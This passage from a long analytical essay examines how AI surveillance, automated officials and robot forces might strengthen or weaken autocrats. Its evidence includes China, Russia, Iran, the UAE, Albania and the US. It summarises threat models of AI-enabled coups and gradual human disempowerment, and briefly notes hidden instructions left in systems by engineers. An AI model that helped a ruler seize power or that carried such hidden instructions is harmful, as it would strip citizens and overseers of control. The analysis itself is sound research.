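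Monitoring officials would matter in a democracy too. *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?* (Nagawa, 2026) argues that civil servants protect democracy partly because politicians cannot see everything they think and do. They can carry out an abusive order as slowly as possible or leak it to a newspaper. AI makes this harder by combining records that were once in separate systems, which lets an illiberal leader identify and punish large numbers of supposedly disloyal officials.

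Leaking is probably easier to detect than slow-walking, because computers can record who opened a document and when, while slow-walking looks like ordinary slowness. Colonel Balbas might really have needed more time to position his guns, and a system that flagged every delay would also flag many loyal officers. But a leader who doesn't have to prove anything in court could dismiss the slowest tenth of a ministry. He would lose some competent people, so he would still be trading competence for loyalty.

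Monitoring could also stop a coup without identifying any plotters. Officers who want to act together first have to find out whether the others would join them. Gunitsky notes that AI can flag signs such as a change in an official's meeting schedule without an informant. If colonels believe that any unusual meeting will attract attention, each will find it harder to learn what the others think, and all may stay loyal to a president none of them wants.

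### Replacing officials and soldiers

Replacing people with AI appeals to a ruler because it saves money and reduces the risk of dissent. Margarita Simonyan, the head of the Russian state broadcaster RT, has noted with approval that the channel's AI-generated news anchors need no salary or insurance. Gunitsky adds that they will not interrupt a broadcast with an anti-war sign, as the journalist Marina Ovsyannikova did on Russian television in 2022. He also cites a 2025 statement by Russia's digital development minister that AI could replace half of the country's officials, and a 2026 announcement by the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) that AI agents would take over half of federal government operations within two years.

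Elected governments have similar ambitions. Schneier on Security's *AI in Government* (2025) discusses the Department of Government Efficiency, the US cost-cutting office that Elon Musk led informally. It argues that Musk's vision of government by AI had more to do with consolidating power than with helping the public, but adds that another administration could use the same technology well. All of these are plans or announcements, and a minister's claim that AI could do half the work does not show that it can. A newsreader is also easy to replace, since the job is to read a text that somebody else has approved.

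*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) gives the most detailed version of the argument. It was published by Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI. Even dictators need soldiers, civil servants and workers, and this dependence spreads power through society. The paper argues that AI could remove that need if it surpassed top human experts in fields such as strategy and weapons development. A leader could build an AI workforce "singularly loyal" to him. Military robots would obey him, AI officials would run his surveillance and censorship, and AI workers would keep the economy going through a general strike. He could even replace the people who had helped him take power.

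*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a similar argument about an automated army and police force that could put down uprisings. A robot soldier would have no career to protect and no interest in which side was winning. It would not need a share of $1 billion, and a challenger's broadcast would not change its behaviour. Selectorate theory and the coordination game both describe people who compare what they can gain from each side, so they would apply only to any officials and soldiers who were still human.

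Davidson and colleagues expect armed forces to be cautious about fully autonomous weapons, but they think competition could push governments to adopt them in a hurry. They also describe how a head of state might press for military AI that puts his orders above the law. Their argument depends on the systems working reliably and doing what he wants, so it fails if developers have trained them to refuse unlawful orders. It also depends on someone being able to specify whom the systems should obey. On the day Marcos fled, both he and his opponent, Corazon Aquino, took the oath as president of the Philippines. Someone would have had to tell a robot army instructed to obey "the president" which of them that was, and whoever could enter that instruction would have held enormous power.

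### Dependence on a few engineers

Gunitsky and Schneier think the weak point in replacing officials and soldiers with AI is the engineers and data scientists needed to build, maintain and retrain the systems. A dictator usually cannot judge their work, so he exchanges a large group of unreliable people for a much smaller one that he understands even less. Gunitsky and Schneier call these specialists "digital praetorians", after the guards who were supposed to protect Roman emperors and eventually auctioned off the empire.

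Digital praetorians, the engineers who run a ruler's security software, could betray the ruler without firing a shot. In 2023, when the mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin marched his men towards Moscow, Vladimir Putin relied on his security services to tell him what was happening. Gunitsky expects future rulers to get such warnings through software that sorts intercepted messages and camera feeds. Engineers who had made a deal with a rebel could delay the alerts by a few hours or make a recognition system fail.

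These engineers are the 50 out of 60 in the earlier example, and the Kremlin's treatment of them fits the model. When computer specialists began leaving Russia in 2022, it gave them deferments from conscription, exempted their firms from taxes and subsidised their mortgages. Gunitsky explains that a regime cannot know in advance which engineers it will need, so it has to keep the whole pool. In the model's terms, it is trying to keep S large. If Russia has 5,000 people who could do the job of the 50, a defector's chance of a place under the next ruler drops from 83% to 1%.

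Better AI agents could have the same effect, and that is the main reason to doubt that this dependence will last. If an agent can help an ordinary programmer understand and repair an unfamiliar system, many more people can do the work, and if it can do the repairs alone, the ruler needs fewer people. OpenAI's own measurements suggest that agents are gaining these abilities unevenly, since its agents succeed at most assignments to monitor training runs but only a quarter of those to write the code that serves models. Gunitsky says only that AI will not run itself "at least for the foreseeable future", and mentions a prominent AI researcher who told him that it soon would.

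Even then, the dictator would be unable to judge the work. He would be relying on an AI system to maintain and check other AI systems, and he could not easily tell whether a former engineer had left a hidden instruction in it. He could buy systems from different suppliers and have them check each other, which would help against a single saboteur but not against a flaw that all the systems shared.

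Engineers with the power to remove a ruler would not necessarily help the public. Praetorian guards who removed one Roman emperor usually installed another. A ruler who has to please 50 engineers is less secure than one with a large and replaceable staff, but selectorate theory predicts that he will spend his money on the engineers and neglect everyone else. The engineers could side with the public, as some of Marcos's officers did, but their position would not force them to.

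### Dependence on foreign suppliers

Most autocracies cannot build the most advanced AI themselves, so they would have to rent it. The UAE has one of the most ambitious automation plans, but the American companies OpenAI and Oracle will operate its giant new data centre in Abu Dhabi. Gunitsky points out that Washington would therefore have some control over the UAE's digital praetorians. He cites an example from June 2026, when the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from the two most advanced models of Anthropic, an American AI company. Anthropic switched the models off for everyone until the government lifted the controls on 30 June.

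Foreign guards are useful to a ruler because they have few local allies, little chance of taking the throne, and fewer reasons to hesitate before firing on a local crowd. The Byzantine emperors employed Scandinavian soldiers in their Varangian Guard, and in 2011 Abu Dhabi's crown prince paid a company belonging to Erik Prince, an American military contractor, half a billion dollars to build a foreign battalion for use against internal revolts. A foreign AI company offers similar advantages, but a foreign government could order it to shut down all of the ruler's agents at once, a risk that mercenaries do not pose.

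Rulers may still depend on foreign suppliers as agents improve. A ruler can download a published model and run it on his own machines, where nobody abroad can switch it off. This gives him some independence if the model is good enough, and a censorship office may not need the best one. But he still needs chips, and if his rivals rent better models than he can download, he may decide to rent as well. China is in a stronger position because Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Baidu build advanced models, but these companies are private, so even there the Communist Party depends on people outside its own agencies.

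This reply also holds only if the supplier's government is willing to act. The US government can cut off a Gulf monarchy, but may have little reason to if the monarchy is an ally and a good customer. And no foreign supplier would restrain a US president who used American AI against Americans.

### The people who carry out coercion

Finding a dissident is much easier than arresting one. AI gives autocrats great powers of surveillance, but they still rely on people to carry out coercion, and those people can shirk, defect or disobey. *Authoritarian AI’s Last-Mile Problem* (Lian, 2026) names this difficulty after the final stretch of a delivery, which is often the most expensive. AI also makes mistakes about whom to arrest, as *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* argues, but the last-mile problem would remain even if every prediction were correct.

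In 1989 the Stasi had 280,000 employees and informants and knew a great deal about the opposition, but East Germany's leaders still depended on police, soldiers and border officers to stop it. On 9 October, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the police and soldiers waiting there let them pass. A month later, as a crowd pressed against the Bornholmer Strasse border crossing in Berlin, a Stasi officer named Harald Jäger opened the gate on his own initiative after his superiors failed to give him clear instructions.

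This is the most convincing of the three replies for now. A ruler can control many people with software that freezes bank accounts or cancels train tickets without a policeman, but somebody still has to search flats, guard prisons and clear squares. Farrell and Shalizi doubt that even artificial general intelligence would give anyone a truly post-human bureaucracy, and an office that arrests people is harder to automate than one that issues permits.

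It is also the reply that depends most directly on robots. Drones can already watch and kill, so a ruler willing to kill on a large scale might need fewer soldiers fairly soon. Arresting people is harder for a machine, and most governments prefer taking prisoners to massacring people, since massacres can turn wavering officers against them. If robots learn to do a policeman's physical work at a reasonable cost, Lian's objection will be much weaker. The robots will need mechanics and spare parts, but a country with thousands of mechanics can easily replace a disloyal one.

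A ruler would benefit from automation long before it could replace everyone he depends on. Suppose it cuts the number of guards he needs from 1,000 to 100, while the pool of possible guards stays at 100,000. He can choose the most devoted, perhaps all from his home province, and pay each of them ten times as much from the same budget. A challenger would also need only 100 guards, so a defector's chance of a place under him falls from 1% to 0.1%. Partial automation helps a ruler if the few people he still needs are easy to replace, but endangers him if they are rare specialists.

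A ruler would still need today's officers to test the machines and hand over their duties, and officers who expected to be replaced would have good reason to obstruct him. China's local officials similarly obstructed Zero Trust, with much less at stake. But a ruler can choose the order in which he replaces people. If he began with border guards and tax clerks and left the palace guard until last, the officers most able to stop him would have little reason to object in the early years.

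## What AI surveillance can and cannot do for a ruler

A ruler with obedient police still has to tell them whom to arrest. Surveillance for this purpose has five steps: the state collects information, identifies the people in it, predicts which of them will cause trouble, checks the predictions and acts on them. AI has made collection and identification much cheaper. It is far less reliable at predicting what ordinary people will do than at identifying them, and acting on the predictions still takes a lot of staff.

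### Collection and identification

Twentieth-century secret police collected more information than they could read. Bencherif, in *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship*, repeats the historian Yuval Noah Harari's point that the KGB, the Soviet secret police, never had enough people to go through millions of reports a day. African governments have also kept tax, bank and phone records for decades, mostly without looking at them. AI can search such records in seconds. Feldstein and Joshi (2026), in *The Disruptive Politics of AI*, note that it can also search private messages and drone footage, and that falling prices for running advanced models make all this affordable for poorer states.

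Bencherif cites a March 2026 study by the Institute of Development Studies and the African Digital Rights Network, which found that 11 African governments had spent more than $2 billion on AI surveillance, over $470 million of it in Nigeria. The governments say they are fighting crime, but the researchers found little evidence that the cameras reduce crime, and found them clustered in neighbourhoods where opposition parties organise. According to an interview in The Diplomat's *The Sentinel State* (2024), governments that import Chinese equipment see a real improvement in their surveillance but do not get China's system, which also depends on the Communist Party's organisation.

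Identification works best when the police already know whom they want. Moscow's metro has a facial-recognition system called Sphera. In a court record published by the Russian human rights group OVD-Info, two officers testified that a Sphera operator texted them in August 2022 that a woman wanted for taking part in a rally had just entered a station. They took her off the train. Police also use the system before protests. Masri, in *Facial recognition is helping Putin curb dissent*, describes a bank employee whom police stopped in the metro on his way to an anti-war demonstration, a little over a week after he had stood alone in a square with a home-made poster. OVD-Info counted 141 preventive detentions of this kind in 2022, according to Biometric Update's *Russia allegedly using facial recognition to preventatively detain protesters*.

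Facial recognition makes mistakes too, and in the United States it has led to wrongful arrests. But police can easily correct a false match if they care to, by asking for a passport, whereas no document lets them check a prediction that somebody will join a protest next month.

### Prediction and the calibration dilemma

The political scientists Jason Anastasopoulos and Jie Lian think authoritarian AI runs into trouble when it is used for prediction. Suppose a system gives every citizen a risk score, and the police investigate everyone above a cutoff. If they lower the cutoff to miss fewer opponents, they also investigate more innocent people, who become angry and take up police time. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this trade-off "the autocrat's calibration dilemma" in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*.

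The dilemma is severe because real opponents are rare. In a population of a million with ten real threats, a system that correctly classifies 99% of threats and 99% of innocents would flag about ten threats. It would also flag 1% of the other 999,990 people, or about 10,000 innocents. Only about one flagged person in a thousand would be a threat.

Anastasopoulos and Lian say that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic. Better accuracy does change the results, though:

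| Accuracy | Threats flagged | Innocents flagged | Chance that a flagged person is a threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | about 10 | about 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 99.99% | about 10 | about 100 | 9% |
| 99.999% | about 10 | about 10 | 50% |

Innocent people outnumber threats on the list until the error rate falls to the share of threats in the population, which here is 1 in 100,000. At that rate, the list would have 20 names for the whole city, and the police could check them in a few days. So the claim is too strong as a point about arithmetic. But if the system scanned the city daily and its mistakes fell on different people each time, ten false alarms a day would add up to 3,650 a year, against the same ten threats.

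Their other arguments are better, because they give reasons to doubt that a system could ever be so accurate. People who know which signals the police look for avoid them by using coded language, leaving their phones at home or talking in person, so a model trained on their past behaviour may no longer detect them. Local officials also distort the data. They leave incidents out if their superiors want stability, and exaggerate threats if their superiors want vigilance. Finally, developers can test face matching against photographs of known people, but they can't test predictions about who would have joined an uprising that never happened.

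Opponents are hard to find when they are rare, but in a real uprising there are so many that finding them doesn't help a ruler much. Suppose 100,000 of the million people are ready to march. A 99% accurate system would flag 99,000 of them and only 9,000 others, so more than nine in ten of the people it flagged would be ready to march. But the police would have 108,000 people to arrest.

### When false alarms are cheap

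A ruler may not mind flagging 10,000 innocent people if little happens to them. Suppose each real opponent the police miss costs the ruler $1 million. Catching ten then saves $10 million, so at 99% accuracy the system is worth using as long as each false alarm costs less than $1,000. A threatening text message costs almost nothing and a visit from a neighbourhood official perhaps $50, but a year in prison costs far more than $1,000, even before counting the anger of the prisoner's relatives. At 99.99% accuracy, there are only 100 false alarms, so the limit rises to $100,000 each. A ruler can therefore afford to mildly harass the people today's inaccurate systems flag, and could afford to treat them more harshly if the systems became more accurate.

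Some rulers also don't see harm to innocent people as a drawback, and officials who suspect a whole group have little need for accurate predictions about its individual members. In Xinjiang, the region in western China where most Uyghurs live, a police system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform links identity cards to physical characteristics and looks for behaviour classed as a sign of instability. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) notes that the authorities sometimes act on uncertain, probabilistic results. Tokson (2025), in *The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance*, describes checkpoints there that compare Uyghurs' faces with photographs taken at compulsory health checks, and apps that alert the police to Quran verses on a phone.

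Tokson, a law professor, points to another use of surveillance that does not require prediction. If cameras record nearly everyone speeding or jaywalking at some point, the police have legal grounds to stop almost anyone. A ruler can then choose a target and look up an offence afterwards, and the system's record of that offence may be perfectly accurate.

China's health codes show how penalties that are easy to impose can cause a ruler problems when they are used on many people. During the pandemic, an app gave people a green, yellow or red code, which could determine whether they were allowed to travel, enter public places or leave home. Some people got red codes without a clear explanation or a workable way to appeal. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to stop them travelling to a protest about their frozen savings. This was deliberate misuse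 rather than a false alarm, and it took much less work than arresting the depositors, but people learned from it that a red code might have nothing to do with their health.

In November 2022, protests against the lockdowns broke out in several cities, where people held up blank sheets of paper so there was nothing to censor. On 7 December the government announced its most sweeping easing of restrictions since the pandemic began, while police detained or pressured some of the protesters. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this "threshold whiplash", in which a regime tightens its controls, provokes a backlash and abruptly loosens them. The surveillance system failed to prevent the protests, but people were protesting mainly against being locked down, and they might have done so even if every code had been correct. The case is better evidence that surveillance cannot contain a grievance shared by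 millions than that false alarms bring down a policy.

### Checking the alerts and acting on them

Human review is supposed to catch the system's mistakes, but Anastasopoulos and Lian expect it to create a backlog of alerts that eliminates the speed that made AI attractive. If an analyst needs an hour for each alert, 10,000 alerts would take about six full-time staff a year. If the system produced 10,000 new alerts every day for every million inhabitants, the police would need roughly 2,100 analysts per million. The Stasi had about 5,600 staff per million, so a determined police state could pay for the review, although an hour with somebody's file may not reveal what they intend to do.

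AI agents could do much of this reading. If a second check were also 99% accurate and made its mistakes independently of the first, it would reduce 10,000 false alarms to about 100. But an agent that reads the same phone records as the first system will probably flag people because of the same innocent coincidences, so the improvement would be smaller.

Officials can also skip the review. Tech Policy Press' *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism* summarises a comparison of six deployed systems, including Lavender, an Israeli military system. The researchers concluded that Lavender lets users follow its recommendations without much human review, which leaves few ways to contest a decision.

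A ruler also needs people to visit those whom surveillance identifies. China employs many neighbourhood agents for this, including large numbers of "grid workers" who each watch over a small group of households. For *Under Watchful Eyes*, Guo (2024) interviewed some of these agents in Shaanxi province. Many neighbourhoods score their agents each month on a ten-point scale. An agent who skips a visit to someone on the watch list loses one point, and one who fails to stop a complaint from turning into collective action loses two to five. The agents know the residents, so they can promise help to one person and threaten another. In Guo's statistical analysis, more agents made complaints less likely to grow into unrest, but more cameras did not.

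These agents sometimes shirk, as policemen and soldiers do, and AI also helps the government supervise them. The sociologist Han Zhang studied 51,611 Chinese government contracts and found that protests decreased in cities that monitored their grid workers digitally, according to the Population Studies and Training Center's *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (2026). The workers carry phones that track their movements, and they must upload live photographs to prove they are on patrol. AI surveillance may therefore help a ruler partly by monitoring his own employees.

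### The evidence from China

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known test of whether the technology reduces unrest. It uses news reports of 9,267 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020. About a quarter were protests, and the rest were public demands and threats, such as threatened boycotts. The researchers also searched nearly three million government contracts and found about 28,000 that police and other security agencies had awarded to facial-recognition companies.

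Unrest in a prefecture, an administrative area below the province, led its security agencies to buy more facial recognition. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (a common measure of how much a figure usually varies), these purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the following quarter.

It was harder to find out whether the purchases then reduced unrest, because police buy most where unrest is worst, and a simple comparison could make the technology look like a cause of protest. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which police can't control. On days when unrest was breaking out elsewhere in China, local conditions such as rain and thunder affected whether it also broke out in a given prefecture. They compared the size of this effect between prefectures that had already bought a lot of facial recognition and those that had bought little. One extra standard deviation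 of AI reduced the effect of the weather by about a quarter, and AI combined with high-resolution cameras reduced it by half. Cameras alone did not effectively suppress unrest. AI bought by hospitals, schools and other bodies outside the security services didn't either, so the result probably doesn't just reflect competent local governments that like new technology.

A reduction of a quarter is substantial, but it leaves most of the weather-driven unrest in place. The simplest version of the estimate is only borderline statistically significant, and prefectures that bought more AI may have differed in ways the researchers could not measure. The researchers also say they do not think China's political stability rests primarily on AI. The paper's title refers to a feedback loop. Companies that won security contracts after unrest had produced around 49% more software two years later and became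 three times as likely to start exporting. Repression therefore helped pay for better AI, some of which the companies sold to other customers and abroad.

*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a larger study from 2026, supports the main finding. It used computer vision to find cameras in 8.2 million street photographs and compared their locations with those of 136,330 protests. Cities with more facial recognition had fewer protests, especially where cameras were dense. Cameras alone reduced protests within about 200 metres but made no reliable difference to a city's total, and some of the nearby protests seem to have moved a block or two away. The researchers' explanation is that facial recognition lets the police find organisers before a protest grows. This is compatible with Xu (2020), who found that digital surveillance in Chinese counties led to more arrests of political activists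 and more spending on public security.

These results are evidence against the view that AI surveillance does very little. But they don't refute Anastasopoulos and Lian, who accept that AI is good at identifying known people and object to claims that it can predict how everyone else will behave. For example, an organiser with a record of protest is much easier to find than someone who will become an organiser later.

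National protest counts are weaker evidence of surveillance's effects than they seem. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* that recorded dissent in China kept rising as surveillance expanded. More recently, Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor 2026* (2026) recorded 846 protests from April to June, 45% fewer than a year earlier. But it attributes much of the decline to a censorship campaign that began in February, after which posts about protests on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, fell by an estimated 50%. When a count relies on social media, it is hard to tell whether there were fewer protests or only fewer posts about them. A rise in protests, even if reliably measured, would not show that surveillance had failed, because there might have been more without it.

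Most of these protests also don't threaten the government. In the same quarter, homeowners led 36% of them, workers 24% and rural residents 18%. A ruler can tolerate a dispute over property-management fees, and may learn from it which local officials are doing a bad job. The protests of November 2022 were different because people in many cities shared one complaint and some criticised the national leadership.

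### The panopticon bluff

Surveillance can also change how people behave when nobody is watching them. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed a prison, the panopticon, in which a central guard could look into any cell but prisoners could never tell whether he was watching them. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that AI has a similar effect, which they call the "panopticon bluff": governments and the companies that sell AI exaggerate what it can do, and citizens who believe them censor themselves. This self-censorship saves the ruler a great deal of work, but it also hides what people think, so the ruler may mistake silence for support.

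A bluff should lose its effect as people learn what the system misses, and some evidence suggests that it does. Chen and Zhan (2025), in *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?*, studied two Chinese pilot projects that coincided with national surveys. New surveillance made people considerably more compliant at first, but the effect faded, and strengthening the surveillance didn't bring it back. Chen and Zhan think people got used to being watched and revised their estimates of the risk. But they studied everyday compliance, and people who stop worrying about minor rules may still be afraid to organise a march.

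The protest studies suggest that the bluff is only part of the explanation. If surveillance deterred protesters mainly because they believed they were being watched, visible cameras should reduce protests even without facial recognition, but across a whole city they don't. Protests fall where the police can identify people by their faces. The cameras in Moscow's metro, for instance, posed a real risk to protesters.

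Iran is the clearest case of people ignoring cameras in large numbers. After the protests that began in 2022, the government installed AI-equipped street cameras to catch women who broke the rules on covering their hair, but many women kept breaking them. In January 2026 millions of people joined protests in all 31 provinces, the largest since 1979. The government responded with live ammunition and foreign militias. It also cut off the internet from 8 January, which Human Rights Watch's *Iran’s Internet Blackout Concealing Atrocities* (2026) says severely hampered efforts to verify the killings. A blackout also limits a government's own digital surveillance, because it stops people from sending the messages that police would otherwise read.

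Nobody knows how many people died in the uprising. The authorities reported 3,117 deaths. HRANA, a human rights news agency, had confirmed 7,015 by 15 February, including 214 members of the security forces, and was reviewing 11,744 more. Mai Sato, the UN's special rapporteur on human rights in Iran, said reports she had received suggested the total might reach the tens of thousands, according to Euronews (2026). Whatever the true number, the cameras did not prevent the uprising, and the government survived because enough armed men were willing to shoot.

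Surveillance may have been more useful afterwards. The UK government's *Country bulletin Iran* reports that one human rights news agency had recorded 42,324 arrests and 11,026 summonses by 28 January. The figures don't show how the police found these people, so they are weak evidence that AI helped. But once a crowd has gone home, the police again have a limited number of faces to match and plenty of time, and facial recognition works well under those conditions.

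### Opponents and would-be autocrats

Rulers and their opponents both use digital technology. Feldstein and Joshi report that average digital repression worldwide rose from 0.12 to 0.16 on their index between 2021 and 2025, and they consider AI a big factor. The index also covers internet shutdowns and disinformation, so we can't tell from it how much of the rise is due to AI. Feldstein and Joshi add that the same technologies help people organise and expose corruption. Young protesters with smartphones forced the leaders of Nepal and Bangladesh from office, and in Hungary the exposure of corruption and new channels outside the state-controlled media helped voters remove a powerful incumbent.

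These examples are encouraging, but they mostly involve phones and social media, which are much less powerful than a ministry's AI. Bencherif is more pessimistic about Africa, where the state and its foreign suppliers have the computing power, the data and the engineers. Opponents who organise online also depend on a network that the government can shut down, as Iran's did. Hungary's opposition had the advantage of an election it could win, which apps can't provide.

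Carrozza and colleagues think AI surveillance may help aspiring autocrats more than established ones. China spent decades building up its neighbourhood committees and local police before it added AI, so the new tools improved a system that already worked. A government without such a system can now buy cameras, facial recognition and software as a package, often labelled a "safe city", though without China's network of informants and grid workers. But a leader who still has to win elections may only need to know who organises the opposition's rallies, and he could learn that from a few thousand well-placed cameras.

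## How decisions could pass to AI systems without a seizure of power

Public decisions could pass to AI systems even in a country where nobody wants AI to rule, through a series of choices that each look like ordinary management. Unlike a leader's purchase of cameras to follow the opposition, this shift would not need to be deliberate.

Suppose an agency uses an AI system to help decide claims for housing benefit. At first, the system reads each file and recommends an answer, and officials decide. The recommendations are good, so after a year the officials approve nearly all of them. The finance ministry notices and cuts the reviewing staff. The officials who can judge a claim on their own retire, and nobody trains replacements. A new minister wants officials to judge the claims themselves again, but learns that this would take years and leave many claimants unpaid in the meantime. The law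 still says that an official decides every claim, but in practice the agency has delegated those decisions to the AI system.

### The evidence for each stage

Governments already take a lot of advice from AI. The UAE uses it to track the performance of its ministries and has approved a system meant to speed up law-making by up to 70%, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE to deploy agentic AI across 50% of government*. *Gradual Disempowerment* predicts that politicians will ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what the current law is.

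Psychologists call approval by habit "automation bias" and have studied it for decades. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students watch gauges in a simulated cockpit, and gave some of the students a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid missed an event, students with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though gauges they knew to be reliable contradicted it.

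Experienced professionals don't always defer to a computer's recommendation. A 2011 law in Kentucky required judges to consider a computed risk score before deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. The legal scholar Megan Stevenson found that the scores changed the judges' decisions only modestly, and that the judges gradually returned to their old habits. Judges have their own opinions about defendants and enough authority to act on them, which a junior benefits officer may not have.

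The officer may not have time to read the file either. Suppose 100 officials handle 2,000 claims in an eight-hour day, which allows 24 minutes per claim. If the ministry cuts the staff to 10, each claim gets less than two and a half minutes, which is enough to read a recommendation but not the file. Even officials who distrust the system could then hardly avoid approving its recommendations by habit.

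Something similar happened in Australia with software much simpler than AI. Under a scheme that began in 2016 and became known as Robodebt, the welfare agency divided a person's yearly income from tax records by 26 and compared the result with the income the person had reported each fortnight. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then nothing while on benefits in the second half, appeared to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight. Officials had previously checked about 20,000 such discrepancies a year by hand. Without those checks, the agency sent out about 20,000 notices a week, and people had to find old payslips to prove that they owed nothing. The agency claimed at least A$1.7 billion in unlawful debts from about 433,000 people before the government abandoned the method in November 2019.

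The best evidence that people lose skills by relying on AI comes from medicine. In a 2025 paper in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to point out possible growths during colonoscopies. Before the AI arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations. Within months of its introduction, they found one in only 22.4% of the examinations they did without it. The patients may have differed between the two periods, and judging a benefits claim is a different skill, so the result is only suggestive for government.

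The evidence for the last stage, costly reversal, is mixed. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, points out that technologies often become hard to abandon because of sunk costs, routines and the need to coordinate with others, rather than because they are better. After Britain settled on one railway gauge in 1846, for example, changing it would have meant changing everyone's trains. An agency whose AI exchanges data with six other ministries faces a similar coordination problem. But Robodebt ended after court challenges, although it took years, and the agency could still calculate a debt without it. A government that had lost its skilled staff would find it much harder to abandon such a system.

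### What governments have handed over so far

The UAE has announced the most far-reaching plan, which is to give agents half of government operations within two years. Its official statement, *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, promises "autonomous execution and decision-making". But the first four agents, as described in *Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum attends national retreat*, mostly support employees who still make the decisions. One helps procurement teams, one checks data for tax audits, one finds information for customer-service staff and one helps technicians with computer problems.

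The next agents may make more of the decisions. Dubai Municipality is building one that would check villa drawings against the building code and issue permits, cutting approval from days to minutes, according to Noqta's *UAE Starts the Clock on Agentic Government* (2026). *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026) reports that in August the federal programme also moved from services into policy-making and strategy, under the principle "Human leads, AI enables". In November the cabinet approved a strategy and a shared platform called FedAI, where ministries can build and run agents inside government infrastructure. Its 17 partners include Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Google Cloud, according to Faisal's *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government* (2026).

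Ministers can overrule these agents, and the ruling families can overrule the ministers. The agents have not made the UAE authoritarian, because the public already had no way to vote out the country's rulers before the programme began. They could make the government more technocratic, and perhaps harder for the rulers to run without AI. During the two years, ministers will be assessed partly on how fast they adopt the new system. The announcement also promises training for employees, 80,000 of them according to *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting*. But a minister judged partly on speed has little reason to keep a second team that can do the work without AI.

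Albania's case got more attention but has so far involved much less delegation. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, an AI system with a human face and voice, as a minister that would manage and award all public contracts and make the process "100% free of corruption", according to MercoPress' *Albania appoints AI minister to handle tenders* (2025). Diella had already worked as an assistant on the government's public services website. It had recorded 972,000 interactions, and 36,000 new documents carried its digital seal, according to ebizforum.

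Diella is not legally a minister. DW reports that the decree appointing the cabinet does not name it and makes Rama responsible for "the establishment and functioning of the virtual minister". He can therefore overrule it whenever he likes. Diella does not yet award contracts, though that is the plan, and SamSearch's *Albania Unveils AI-Driven Procurement System to Enhance Public Transparency* describes full digitalisation of procurement as a target for before 2030. If Diella does award contracts, a losing bidder who suspects favouritism will have to ask who wrote its criteria. Removing officials from a tender gives more power to whoever configures the software, and under the decree that person answers to the prime minister.

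In the United States, agencies have used AI for narrower tasks, some with serious consequences. ProPublica reported in June 2025 that the cost-cutting Department of Government Efficiency had used an AI tool to find contracts that the Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. The tool read only about the first 10,000 characters of each contract and sometimes got the contract's value badly wrong. It marked more than 2,000 contracts as "munchable", meaning they could be cancelled. Veterans Affairs staff were supposed to review the list, and ProPublica found that at least two dozen of the contracts on it had since been cancelled.

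The Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency, is closer to the imaginary benefits office. It lost about a quarter of its staff in 2025 and that November began introducing agents from the software company Salesforce in several offices, including the one that hears taxpayers' appeals. The agents search and summarise cases. The company said they had no authority to make final decisions or pay out money, so an employee can overrule them. The staff cuts came first, so officials may have come to rely on the summaries simply because they had too much to read. A White House memorandum of April 2025 requires human oversight and a way to appeal where AI is the main basis for an important decision, although an agency's chief AI officer can grant waivers.

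In each of these governments, an identifiable politician or official started the delegation to AI. None of these examples shows an AI system making important decisions that no official can overrule.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by the AI researcher Jan Kulveit and five co-authors, describes where many such decisions could lead. Its argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures currently serve people's interests fairly well.
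2. They do so partly because people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting, and partly because they need people's work.
3. As AI takes over the work, both kinds of influence become weaker.
4. AI also gets better results on whatever these systems already reward, including things that harm people.
5. Problems in one system spread to the others, as when AI companies spend their profits on lobbying for favourable laws.
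6. Eventually people can no longer command resources or influence what happens.

The paper's argument depends mostly on its claim that governments expanded schooling and political rights partly because they needed educated workers, taxpayers and motivated soldiers. People credit elections for these gains because elections are easy to see. The state's need for its people is harder to notice because no state has yet been able to do without them. If the paper is right, voting could become weaker as states need people less, even if electoral law doesn't change.

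Decisions could pass to AI systems without anyone planning it. A company that insists on human review loses business to one that doesn't, and a government that keeps human planners worries about rivals that use faster machines. The UAE's assessment of ministers is a small example of the same pressure inside one government. Families and firms may also stop paying for training in skills they expect AI to take over, which would make AI take them over sooner.

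In what the paper calls "relative disempowerment", life may seem good because crime falls, public services improve, and people still vote. But politicians depend on AI to draft and interpret the law, and the board that oversees one AI system needs another to understand it. In "absolute disempowerment", people struggle to meet basic needs or live under a state that treats them as a nuisance. Relative disempowerment is closer to authoritarian technocratic rule as people usually imagine it. Whether it is authoritarian depends on whether an election could still lead to different decisions, which would be hard to know unless voters tried to change them.

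The paper doesn't estimate how likely any of this is, and the steps it describes depend on AI that can replace people in nearly everything. If people are still needed for a fifth of the work, including running the power stations, they keep a lot of leverage. The paper also assumes that states treat people well in large part because they need them, which is disputed.

### The intelligence curse

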